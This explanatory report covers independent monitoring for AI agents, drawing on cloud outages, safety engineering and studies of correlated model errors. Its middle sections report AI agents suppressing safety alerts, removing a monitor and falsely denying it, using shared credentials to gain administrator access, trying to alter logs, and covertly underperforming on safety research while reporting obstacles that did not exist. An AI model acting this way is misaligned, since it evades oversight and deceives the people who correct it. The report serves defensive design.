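Customers also couldn't open support cases until 09:40. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a subsystem that supplies account data returned incorrect data, so the site turned away legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass this subsystem if it failed to respond, but not if it responded with incorrect data.

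The outage also affected monitoring companies that didn't run on AWS. *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (Hamilton, 2025) describes what happened at incident.io, which pages engineers when their systems fail. The company runs on Google Cloud, but its telephone supplier had an outage from 07:20 to 09:26, which delayed calls and text messages. Failed calls tied up the software that sent every other kind of notification, so emails and app messages were late too.

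Engineers at incident.io had two fixes ready within ten minutes but couldn't install them. Their build process downloaded a basic software image from Docker's registry, which ran on AWS. Nobody had noticed this dependency. The company couldn't release new software until Docker partly recovered at 09:45.

StatusGator tracks outages at thousands of online services. Its dashboard went down at 07:50 UTC because of a surge in visitors. The engineer on call slept through the start of the outage because the AWS failure had also affected the company's paging supplier.

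Both companies also faced far heavier load than usual. At incident.io, load rose to as much as 30 times its normal level, and notifications took up to 60 times as long to process. A large outage triggers alerts everywhere and sends people to status pages, so it can overwhelm a monitoring service that shares no components with the failed system. The beta-factor model would treat the monitor's failure as independent of the outage, and would therefore underestimate how often both are down at the same time.

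### Cloudflare, November 2025: lost traces

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their users and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, it sent every machine in its network a faulty file listing the traits its software uses to recognise automated visitors. A change to database permissions had filled the file with duplicate entries, which took it over the software's size limit (Cloudflare, 2025). The software crashed and returned errors instead of web pages.

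The outage cut off Langfuse, a service that records traces of applications built on language models, including agents. Langfuse ran three separate regions on AWS, which was working normally, but all traffic to them went through Cloudflare. From 11:33 to 14:40 UTC, most traces never reached Langfuse. Those traces are permanently lost because Langfuse cannot replay records it never accepted (Max, 2025, *Incident Report for Nov 18, 2025*).

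Customers' applications that had been running for some time had stored copies of their instructions and could keep working, but their operators mostly couldn't open Langfuse to see what the applications were doing. An outage of the same length at the payments company would leave about 37,000 tool calls unrecorded in any trace, and at least 12 payment releases would go to the bank in that time.

Langfuse's own test requests failed at 11:33, so it detected the problem at once, but it had few ways to respond. Routing traffic around Cloudflare required changing settings in Cloudflare's dashboard, which the outage had also made inaccessible. Langfuse couldn't announce the problem on its status page until 12:11, because the page's provider also depended on Cloudflare. When the engineers regained partial access to the dashboard, they decided against making an untested routing change during the incident.

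OnlineOrNot, a service that checks whether websites are up, had prepared for such an outage by running on both AWS and Cloudflare and frequently testing the switch between them. According to *OnlineOrNot's lessons from Cloudflare's outage on 2025-11-18* (Rozen, 2025), the program that should have triggered the switch ran on Cloudflare and read its data there, so it failed too. Rozen moved the checks to AWS by hand 28 minutes after he noticed the problem.

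The checks on AWS still relied on Cloudflare to confirm each failure. Between 13:00 and 14:33 the confirmation requests timed out, so OnlineOrNot didn't report sites that were down. It also sent false alerts about scheduled jobs that were running normally. The jobs' heartbeats went to addresses on Cloudflare and never arrived, but the program that looked for missing heartbeats was still working on AWS.

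Hosting a status page separately can also confuse responders. Cloudflare keeps its status page entirely off its own infrastructure, but the page happened to go down during a Cloudflare outage. Some responders took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both systems.

### What was separate and what was shared

All of these companies had duplicated or separated something. The trouble came from a component that the separation had left out.

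| Case | What the company had separated or duplicated | What was still shared |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Alarm servers | The alarm program, moved to the backup while stalled |
| Datadog, 2023 | Regions, clouds and its own release process | Operating system image and update timetable |
| incident.io, 2025 | Cloud provider | Telephone supplier and Docker, both exposed to AWS |
| StatusGator, 2025 | Its monitoring, which came from another company | A paging supplier exposed to AWS |
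| Langfuse, 2025 | Three regions on AWS | Cloudflare, for all incoming traffic |
| OnlineOrNot, 2025 | Checks on two clouds | The program that switched between them |

Several of the companies discovered the connection only during the outage. Datadog's responders didn't know that the update timetable linked their regions, and incident.io hadn't noticed that it needed Docker. A company that asks its suppliers which cloud they use would probably miss both, because the first was a default setting and the second involved a supplier's supplier.

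### Separation in chemical plants

Process plants have dealt with this problem for decades by using one set of equipment to control the process and another, the safety system, to shut it down if control fails. The safety standard IEC 61511 calls for the two to be separate and independent enough that a fault in the control equipment can't compromise the safety system. A plant may relax this only if it builds the control equipment to the safety standard as well.

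Suppose a pump fills a tank, and one sensor reports the level both to the controller and to a safety system that stops the pump at 90%. If the sensor sticks at 40%, the controller keeps pumping, the safety system doesn't intervene, and the tank overflows. IEC 61511 therefore restricts the use of one device for both control and safety when its failure could create a hazard and also disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

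A monitor that reads only the agent's trace is in much the same position as that safety system. If the software that writes the trace stalls halfway through a task, the agent may keep making payments while the monitor reads a record that looks normal except that it ends early.

Two sensors can still fail from the same cause. Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe fitting. Solids can plug the fitting and stop both from reading the pressure, or a technician can miscalibrate both. Physical separation helps with plugging, but guarding against the calibration error requires a different person or procedure for each sensor.

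### Diversity in nuclear plants

In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the seal around a bundle of cables. The fire damaged the wiring of several emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up, because their cables ran close together. Nuclear engineers learned from this fire why backup systems need physical separation, and Zio lists it among his examples of common-cause failure.

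Placing copies of a protection system far apart doesn't help if they all run the same faulty program. NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 guide published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to analyse this danger in reactors. The analyst divides the protection equipment into blocks, assumes that blocks with the same design or software all fail together, and checks whether the remaining blocks could still bring the plant safely through each accident it has to withstand. If they couldn't, the plant needs more diversity, meaning a second way of doing the job that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

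The guide distinguishes six kinds of diversity:

- design: a different technical approach, such as analogue circuits alongside digital ones
- equipment: different manufacturers or models
- function: a different physical way of reaching the same safe state
- human: different people to design, build or test the system
- signal: measurements of different quantities, such as pressure and temperature
- software: different programs for the same task

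By this list, Datadog's three clouds gave it diversity of equipment but not of software. An analyst who grouped its machines by operating system would have had to consider all of them failing at once, and could have seen that customers would lose their alerts in every region without predicting this particular update.

The method still relies on someone drawing the blocks correctly. Reactor engineers work from drawings of equipment that rarely changes, but a company that runs agents rents much of its equipment, and its suppliers may change their own suppliers without telling it. Diversity also costs money, since a second system needs its own design, maintenance and trained staff. Reactor operators pay for it because an accident could be catastrophic, but the expense would be hard to justify for an agent that sorts invoices into folders.

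### What a monitor on shared infrastructure still catches

Not every failure requires a monitor on separate infrastructure. Every server was working when the fraudulent invoice arrived at the payments company, so a monitor in the same data centre would have caught the €18,400 payment as well as one on another continent. The DNS error that let a model escape in September did not affect OpenAI's monitors, so they flagged the escape within 15 minutes.

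A monitor can still be useful during an outage of the platform it runs on if the part it needs is intact. Nearly six hours into AWS's October outage, health checks on its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began taking healthy machines out of service because network settings hadn't yet reached new machines. AWS's monitoring systems detected the problem at 13:52 UTC, 82 minutes after it started, and engineers later turned off the automatic removal.

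The harm to the payments company from sharing infrastructure depends on when harmful calls happen. Its agents make about 105 harmful calls a year. If these are spread evenly, a monitor that is down for 10 hours a year will miss about 0.12 of them a year, or one every eight years. The company's first detector misses 10 or 11 a year even when it is running normally. On these numbers, the company should improve the detector before it pays for a second data centre.

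The answer changes if agents do more harm when their platform is faulty. They may repeat payments that seem to have failed, or look for ways around a service that doesn't respond. Suppose this makes harmful calls a hundred times as frequent during a fault. The two hours a year when the platform and the monitor are down together would then contain about 2.4 harmful calls. If their faults were independent, they would be down together for only 41 seconds a year, with about 0.014 harmful calls in that time. A shared fault can also push many agents into the same mistake within minutes, so the losses may come all at once.

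The factor of one hundred is a guess, and the outage reports don't describe how customers' agents behaved. There is a reason to expect some increase, though, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credential mismatch, and outages produce many ordinary faults of that kind.

A complete outage may be less dangerous than a partial one. If agents can't reach their model or their tools, they can't do anything, so there is little for a monitor to detect. The danger is greater when agents keep working while the monitor is down, as could have happened to Langfuse's customers, or while nobody can sign in to stop them, as on AWS.

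These cases can't show how often that happens or provide a value for β, because companies publish long reports about the days their monitoring failed, not about the outages it survived. Lê-Quôc describes the March 2023 outage as Datadog's first global incident, and StatusGator had gone 11 years without a cloud outage affecting it. Shared failures on this scale seem to be rare, but these lasted for hours.

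## Monitors the agent can alter, and monitors that make the agent's mistakes

Even without an outage, the payments company's monitor could fail to protect it. An agent with enough access could switch off the alerts, or the reviewing model could read the fraudulent invoice and make the same mistake as the agent. In both cases the monitor would keep running, so its availability figures would look normal.

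### Two coding jobs at OpenAI

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its misalignment monitoring during ordinary coding work. Both jobs were internal, and OpenAI listed no outside party as affected (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing part of a testing system. A researcher had earlier told it not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat app. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent first concluded this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and that a subagent warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them. The agent told the researcher only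 that it had sent no messages.

On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying a procedure from one program into another. A different agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it removed the monitor and reported the job as finished without mentioning the removal. When the user asked directly about the removal, the agent gave an answer that OpenAI calls false: "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

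In both cases the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. According to OpenAI's account in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, they "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". The company says it can't yet satisfactorily explain why. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) mentions one possibility, which OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working on its task without understanding why the monitor matters. The other possibility is that agents tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. To tell these apart, OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, restart agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' activations.

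OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). It rated neither at its highest severity, and no software stopped either run. OpenAI already required all internal Codex work to use Auto-Review, the model that checks Codex's permission requests, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI has since given Auto-Review specific instructions about misalignment monitoring, which should help, but the model must still recognise that a change weakens the monitor. OpenAI is also working on a rule under which software would end any workload that lacks the monitoring its category requires, without relying on a model to recognise the problem.

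The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI was still monitoring those agents, but not the work they had started.

The difference is where each monitor runs. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, Codex's own monitoring is hard to switch off because it runs in the service that handles requests to the model, outside the agent's reach. Evaluations are easier to launch without monitoring because OpenAI doesn't require it for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's agents could therefore change only some of its monitors, and they weakened those. A handful of cases can't show how often agents do this.

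### When the agent and the monitor share a login

Suppose the payments company's engineers gave the agents and the monitor the same login because setting up two was more work. A supplier complains about too many automatic emails, and a manager asks an agent to turn off the notifications. The agent turns off every notification in the payment system, including the alerts to the supervisor. If the agent had had its own login, limited to supplier emails, the system would have blocked the change and the supervisor's alerts would have stayed on.

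If an agent mistakenly turns off the alerts, every later payment is unprotected until someone notices, whereas an ordinary mistake affects one payment. The company has about two harmful calls a week, and its two detection stages normally let 0.3 of them through. With the alerts off, both calls get through.

The dashboard wouldn't reveal the problem, because the monitor would still send its heartbeat and read every payment call. The supervisor might notice that the alerts had stopped. With about three alerts a day arriving at random, one day in 23 passes without any, so a single quiet day means little. Two quiet days in a row would happen by chance only about once in 500 times. But a supervisor who is used to false alarms may welcome the quiet and not investigate it.

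None of this depends on the agent's motive. The alerts would be just as silent if an attacker had hidden the instruction in an invoice, or if the model had learned in training to avoid being watched. The company can therefore separate the logins without waiting for OpenAI to explain its agents' behaviour. Motive matters more once the system refuses the change. An agent that has misread an instruction will often stop, while one that is trying to escape monitoring may look for another way to do it.

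A shared login also makes the records less useful. If the payment system's log shows that "accounts-service" changed the alert settings, an investigator can't tell from that entry whether the monitor, one of 200 agents or an engineer did it.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows the risk of letting many agents share a login. By design, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory. OpenAI says agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and they later used it as a starting point to obtain administrator access. A separate login for the monitor helps only if the agent can't read it, and the secrets agents read on 19 July included the security monitoring tool's credentials.

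Some of the separation held. OpenAI saw agents try to alter their logs, but found that none of these attempts affected the copies its monitors read.

Companies use coding agents to maintain the programs that contain their monitoring, so if an agent can't edit the monitoring files, an engineer has to do that work. Engineers would have less to do if the agent proposed changes to the monitoring and a person approved them. Such changes should be rare enough for someone to read each one, but the reviewer also has to notice when a large routine update contains one.

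### Independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. It advises companies never to assume that a single control is fully robust, and to expect that models may attack the controls.

At the payments company, prevention could be a permission that stops agents from changing supplier records. Detection would be the monitor that compares account numbers, and mitigation the hold on flagged payments. Suppose each fails once in ten attempts. If the failures are independent, an agent gets past all three once in 1,000 attempts:

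0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose one administrator login can change all three, and an agent obtains it in one attempt out of 20. The chance of getting past everything is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

That is 51 times in 1,000, and strengthening any of the three controls would barely lower that rate. The calculation resembles the beta-factor model for shared faults, but an agent, unlike a power cut, can search for the shared component.

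OpenAI published this conclusion in August 2026. When the October cases occurred less than two months later, agents could still change the monitoring of some workloads as part of their normal work. OpenAI had warned that gaps reappear as systems change, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks.

### When agent and reviewer are wrong together

Separate logins don't help if the reviewer approves the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent and a reviewing model each misjudge 5% of invoices. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of invoices (0.05 × 0.05). If the reviewer misjudges 40% of the invoices that the agent gets wrong, both are wrong on 2% (0.05 × 0.40).

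| Per 10,000 invoices | Independent errors | Reviewer errs on 40% of the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 475 | 300 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 25 | 200 |
| False alarms on correct work | 475 | 300 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 50% | 50% |

The reviewer on the right lets through eight times as many errors, but a supervisor would have trouble telling the two apart. Each misjudges 500 invoices, so they get the same score when each is tested by itself, and half of each reviewer's alerts are true. The supervisor would see only that the reviewer on the right raises fewer alerts, and might well prefer it.

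### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked independently from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem.

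Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those cases, eight versions failed.

The experiment showed that nobody can calculate the reliability of a pair of versions by multiplying their failure rates, even when the programmers never spoke to each other. It covered only one problem, with student programmers, and doesn't show that a second version is useless.

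Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen. Some cases are harder than others, and separate teams tend to find the same ones hard. If two versions come from the same kind of process, the chance that both fail is:

P(both wrong) = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across cases

Suppose one invoice in eight is hard, for example because the supplier has merged with another firm, and each model gets 40% of the hard invoices wrong and none of the easy ones. Each model is then wrong on 5% of all invoices, and both are wrong on 1/8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2%. These rates match the right-hand column of the table, although neither model influences the other on any invoice.

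Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A third model would cut the errors that every model misses from 200 to 80 per 10,000 invoices, whereas with fully independent errors it would cut them from 25 to about one.

Language models can also make the same mistakes because their training data overlap and because models from one company share training methods. The agent and the reviewer usually read the same material, so a convincing forged invoice may fool both.

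### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The multiple-choice questions came from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
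| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The random baseline understates how often unrelated models would agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The reason for a shared error hardly matters to a company choosing a reviewer, since the reviewer will miss the error either way.

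On Helm, choosing a reviewer from another supplier reduced shared mistakes only a little, and the models' accuracy had a much larger effect. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company increased agreement on wrong answers by more than it did on Helm, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) added another 7.6 points. Models from different suppliers can also make nearly identical mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

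In a third test, which was closer to a reviewer's work, twenty models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. Some of those deviations may not be errors, because people can disagree about what makes a good fit.

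The 60% on Helm and the 40% in the payments example measure different things. Kim and colleagues' figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the company needs to know what share of all the agent's errors the reviewer would approve. If the reviewer also failed on half of the tasks the agent gets wrong, and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it would approve 30% of the agent's errors.

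Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The grading model accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it overrates weaker models. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. A company whose reviewer is weaker than its agent should therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond that:

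κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A κₚ of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two independent models that each put 80% probability on the correct answer to ten-option questions would agree 64.4% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 75% of the time, κₚ is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.30.

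Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

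In one comparison, a small Qwen model got 41% of the questions right in the multiple-choice version, and a larger Llama model got 51%. When a large Qwen model judged their written answers, it marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. Hard questions explained little of this trend, so Eckhardt and Lee's account is probably incomplete for language models.

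Both studies found the same pattern, but neither tested agents. Most of their data come from exam questions, and the models they tested are much weaker than those running agents in late 2026. Goel and colleagues also say they have not shown that similarity causes the judges' bias. Checking work can also be easier than doing it, as when a reviewer only has to compare two account numbers. The studies give a company good reason not to assume that its monitor and its agent make independent mistakes, but the company can't learn its own equivalent of the 40% figure from them.

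### A stronger reviewer or a different one

Choosing a reviewer from another model family to avoid shared mistakes may mean using a weaker model, if the most capable one available comes from the agent's own family. A weaker model may not understand what a strong agent is doing, and would then miss errors that a model from the agent's family would catch.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI got better results with reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had tuned their instructions for that model. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the larger Qwen and Llama judges were less biased towards similar models than the smallest ones were, though the two Gemma judges were equally biased. A developer may also choose a monitor from the same model family to avoid sending transcripts of an unreleased model to a competitor.

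But in the same study, Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on answers supplied by weaker ones. The strong models improved more when their initial mistakes differed from those of the weaker models, which suggests that a weaker model's answers can contain information that a stronger model lacks.

The payments company could compare three reviewers. One belongs to the agent's model family and misjudges 5% of invoices. The other two come from different families and each misjudge 12%.

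| Reviewer | Agent's errors missed, of 500 | False alarms, on 9,500 correct invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, errs on 40% of the agent's errors | 200 | 300 |
| Weaker, with independent errors | 60 | 1,140 |
| Weaker, errs on 45% of the agent's errors | 225 | 975 |
| Same family plus the weaker one with independent errors | 24 | 1,404 |

The two weaker reviewers have the same overall accuracy, but one misses far fewer errors than the same-family reviewer and the other misses more. The agent's errors are probably concentrated on hard invoices, where a weak model is likely to do worse than its average. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to choose a reviewer.

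The choice of reviewer should depend on the share of the agent's actual errors that each one misses, weighed against its false alarms. To measure this, the company would have people check a sample of the agent's work, then give each reviewer the errors they found, mixed with correct cases. Finding 50 errors would mean checking about 1,000 invoices by hand, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. Fifty errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer that misses 20 of them from one that misses six, but distinguishing a 40% miss rate from 35% could take more than a thousand. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's model or the reviewer's, because the result applies only to that pair of models.

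If the company can handle the false alarms, it could use both and hold a payment when either flags it. The pair in the last row catches 176 more errors than the same-family reviewer alone, but raises 1,104 more false alarms. At three minutes per false alarm, that is about 19 minutes of wasted checking for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile if the errors resemble the €18,400 payment, but hard to justify if most are misspelled references.

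Some checks don't rely on a language model's judgement. A fixed rule that compares account numbers will flag the fraudulent invoice however convincing it looks, as long as the account number in the supplier's file is correct. OpenAI tells developers that its misalignment monitoring can miss issues, and advises them to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

Testing a reviewer on the agent's accidental errors provides little evidence about whether it would catch deliberate ones. If the agent's model had learned to avoid oversight, a reviewer from the same model family might have learned to do so too, and a test on ordinary invoices would be unlikely to reveal that.

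Reviewers that don't share the agent's judgement can also miss misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that during safety research Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In a test with matched tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem first, and the company's monitors had not flagged it as misalignment in most of the sessions.

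Either shared judgement or missing evidence could explain that failure. In most sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and a reviewer from another model family would have read the same text. Newer models may leave even less evidence in their chains of thought. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The underperformance was exposed by comparing results across matched tasks, which can't be done from a single transcript.

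## Building a separate monitoring path and testing it

An independent monitoring path can still record activity, detect problems, alert staff and stop the agents' actions if the agents' own platform fails or an agent gains control of it. The payments company already has most of the parts: logs, a monitor, a paging service, a dashboard and a way to hold payments. It has to arrange them so that no single fault or login can disable both the monitoring path and the agents.

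Official guidance offers little help with the design. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards institute, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It reports a lack of trusted standards for monitoring and lists open problems without prescribing a design. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is still developing guidance, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and establish ongoing visibility. A company has to take most of the design details from older industries and recent outages.

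### Records the agents can't edit

The path starts with the environment logs, which the company should copy within seconds to storage in a separate account, preferably with another provider. The login that sends the copies can add records but not change or delete them. No agent has access to the account, and nobody can delete a record until a fixed period has passed.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose a common logging baseline for its research systems. It covers logins and permissions, network traffic, and control-plane activity, which means changes to the systems' own settings. The payments company would add its payment log. The record of settings changes is easy to overlook, but it would show if an agent turned off the supervisor's alerts.

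A missing record should leave a visible gap. In the Agent Status Protocol, Gosmar and colleagues have each sender number its events, so a receiver that gets numbers 61 and 63 knows to look for 62. To expose edits as well, the storage can give each record a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

fₙ = H(recordₙ, fₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, and its output, the fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. Anyone who alters record 500 has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the newest one will still not match the copy the company emails to its auditor each evening.

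These measures protect a record after the payment system has written it, but they would also preserve a false entry. The log can be checked against the bank's list of payments received, which no agent at the company can edit. The list arrives after the money has gone, so it can expose a false entry but not stop the payment.

An outage can also break the link to the storage. Langfuse permanently lost the traces that its customers couldn't deliver during the Cloudflare outage. The payment system should keep each record until the storage confirms receipt, and resend any unconfirmed records when the connection returns.

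### A monitor that can work alone

The monitor needs its own computing resources, login and release schedule. Its login should let it read the copied logs and place a hold, but not release a payment or change a supplier's details.

The monitor also needs its own copy of the supplier file. If an agent wrote the fraudster's account number into the live file, a monitor that checked payments against that file would find a match. A copy from the previous night would reveal the change, and a person could then check it with the supplier.

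To avoid a repeat of Datadog's outage, where one update reached every region within an hour, the company can update the monitor a few days after the agent platform. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so engineers can update one system, check that it still works, and then update the other.

The monitor should be able to confirm what it finds without the agents' cloud. OnlineOrNot's backup checks relied on Cloudflare for this confirmation, so Rozen later decided to replace it with repeated checks from the same region. This gives less protection against false alarms but lets the backup work without Cloudflare.

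### Getting the alert to a supervisor

High-priority alerts should go out by two routes at once, such as an app notification and an automated phone call from a different supplier. Waiting for the first route to fail before trying the second would use up minutes the supervisor may not have. The company also has to ask both suppliers which cloud providers and telephone networks they rely on, because both may depend on the same one.

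The alert message itself should contain the essential facts, such as "€18,400 to a new account, leaves at 10:15." When Rozen received an alert about the Cloudflare outage, the link in it led to an error page. A supervisor who knows the amount and the deadline can act even if the dashboard is down.

The dashboard needs a web address and a login that work without the agent platform. If supervisors normally sign in through a company-wide login service, they also need an emergency account with a physical security key. The address should use a different domain provider. Max explains that Langfuse used Cloudflare to register its domains, manage their settings and route all its traffic, so its engineers had no quick way around the outage. An emergency dashboard can be a single page with the queued payments, their deadlines, the age of the newest record and a button to hold the queue.

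### A stop that works without the agent platform

The pause button on the agent platform is useless if the platform has crashed or an agent controls it. The supervisor needs to be able to intervene at three other points:

- The payment queue can hold a payment whatever the agent does.
- The login service can revoke the agents' access to company systems.
- The bank can reject a release if one of two named employees phones before it processes the file.

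The supervisor should hold the queue first, since it may already contain bad payments and revoking the agent's access may take time. Many systems give a program an access token when it signs in, then accept the token until it expires without checking whether the login is still valid. If tokens last an hour, a revoked agent could continue for up to an hour. Five-minute tokens reduce that to five minutes, but every agent then has to renew its access 12 times an hour.

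OpenAI applies the same principle to its network, where it now restricts high-risk workloads with independent controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox would still face the cluster's restrictions. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent workloads from changing their own network limits.

### Heartbeats and an outside watchdog

A separate monitor can still crash, and it can't send an alert when it does. The company needs a watchdog, a small program that checks for regular heartbeats from the monitor and alerts people when the heartbeats stop. The watchdog should run with a different provider from the monitor and have its own connection to the paging services.

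Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the watchdog raises an alert after three are missed. The alert comes 30 seconds after the last heartbeat, or 20 to 30 seconds after the monitor fails. The supervisor then has most of a 15-minute payment cycle left to respond.

The number of missed heartbeats involves the familiar trade-off between speed and false alarms. If the network randomly loses 1% of the monitor's 8,640 heartbeats a day, the results are:

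| Missed in a row before an alert | Time from last heartbeat to alert | False alerts from one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 86 a day |
| 2 | 20 seconds | About one a day |
| 3 | 30 seconds | About one every four months |

Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so false alerts would be more common than the last row suggests. Gosmar and colleagues use a timeout of 2.5 intervals, or 25 seconds here, to allow for one lost heartbeat and some delay. They also recommend sending heartbeats from the program's main work loop. Heartbeats from a separate part of the program could continue after the main loop had frozen.

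Even that isn't enough if the monitor is running but has lost its source of data. In the network fault at 10:04, the monitor would have kept running without receiving any new payments. To catch this, the payment system can write a numbered test record to its log every minute, and the monitor can send back the newest number it has read. With checks every two minutes, the record with that number should normally be less than four minutes old. If its age reaches five minutes, something between the payment system and the watchdog has failed. In the example, the watchdog would detect the fault by 10:09, before the 10:15 release.

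FirstEnergy's control-room staff got no warning when their alarm software failed in 2003. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires power grid operators to have evidence of a program that notifies control-room staff of such failures. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples, and says that a stalled alarm program must not also stop the watchdog.

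The watchdog can fail too, and so could a second one watching it, so at some point a person has to notice the failure. The watchdog could text two supervisors at eight every morning, and they would check it if no text came. A failure could then go unnoticed for up to a day, but that would matter only if the monitor also failed in that time.

### What agents should do when monitoring stops

The watchdog alerts people when monitoring stops, but the agents may be making 200 calls a minute before anyone responds, so the company has to choose a fail-safe default in advance.

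| Default | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Each action is complete in itself, such as sending an email | Work that stops halfway may leave a database or machine in a bad state |
| Finish the current step | Steps are short and harmless once complete | The current step may be the harmful one, or may take hours |
| Continue with reduced permissions | The agent can prepare work without making it permanent | The permission system may have failed as well |

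Continuing with reduced permissions suits the payments company best. Agents can still read invoices and queue payments, but no payment goes out until monitoring returns. If the agents queue 800 payments an hour, a one-hour monitoring failure delays 800 payments, most of them for invoices that aren't due for weeks.

The payment system should enforce this itself. If it waited for a command to hold the queue, the fault that disabled the monitor could also block the command. The monitor can send its heartbeats and test-record numbers to the payment system as well as to the watchdog. The payment system then releases payments only if the last heartbeat is under 30 seconds old and the newest test record is under five minutes old. If the connection breaks, it holds the queue without needing a command.

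Once the monitor is back, it has to read the backlog before the queue reopens. An hour-long outage leaves 12,000 unread calls. If the monitor can read 240 calls a minute while 200 new ones arrive, it needs five hours to catch up. Reading the payment calls first takes less than four minutes. The company should also look for duplicate payments from agents that received no reply.

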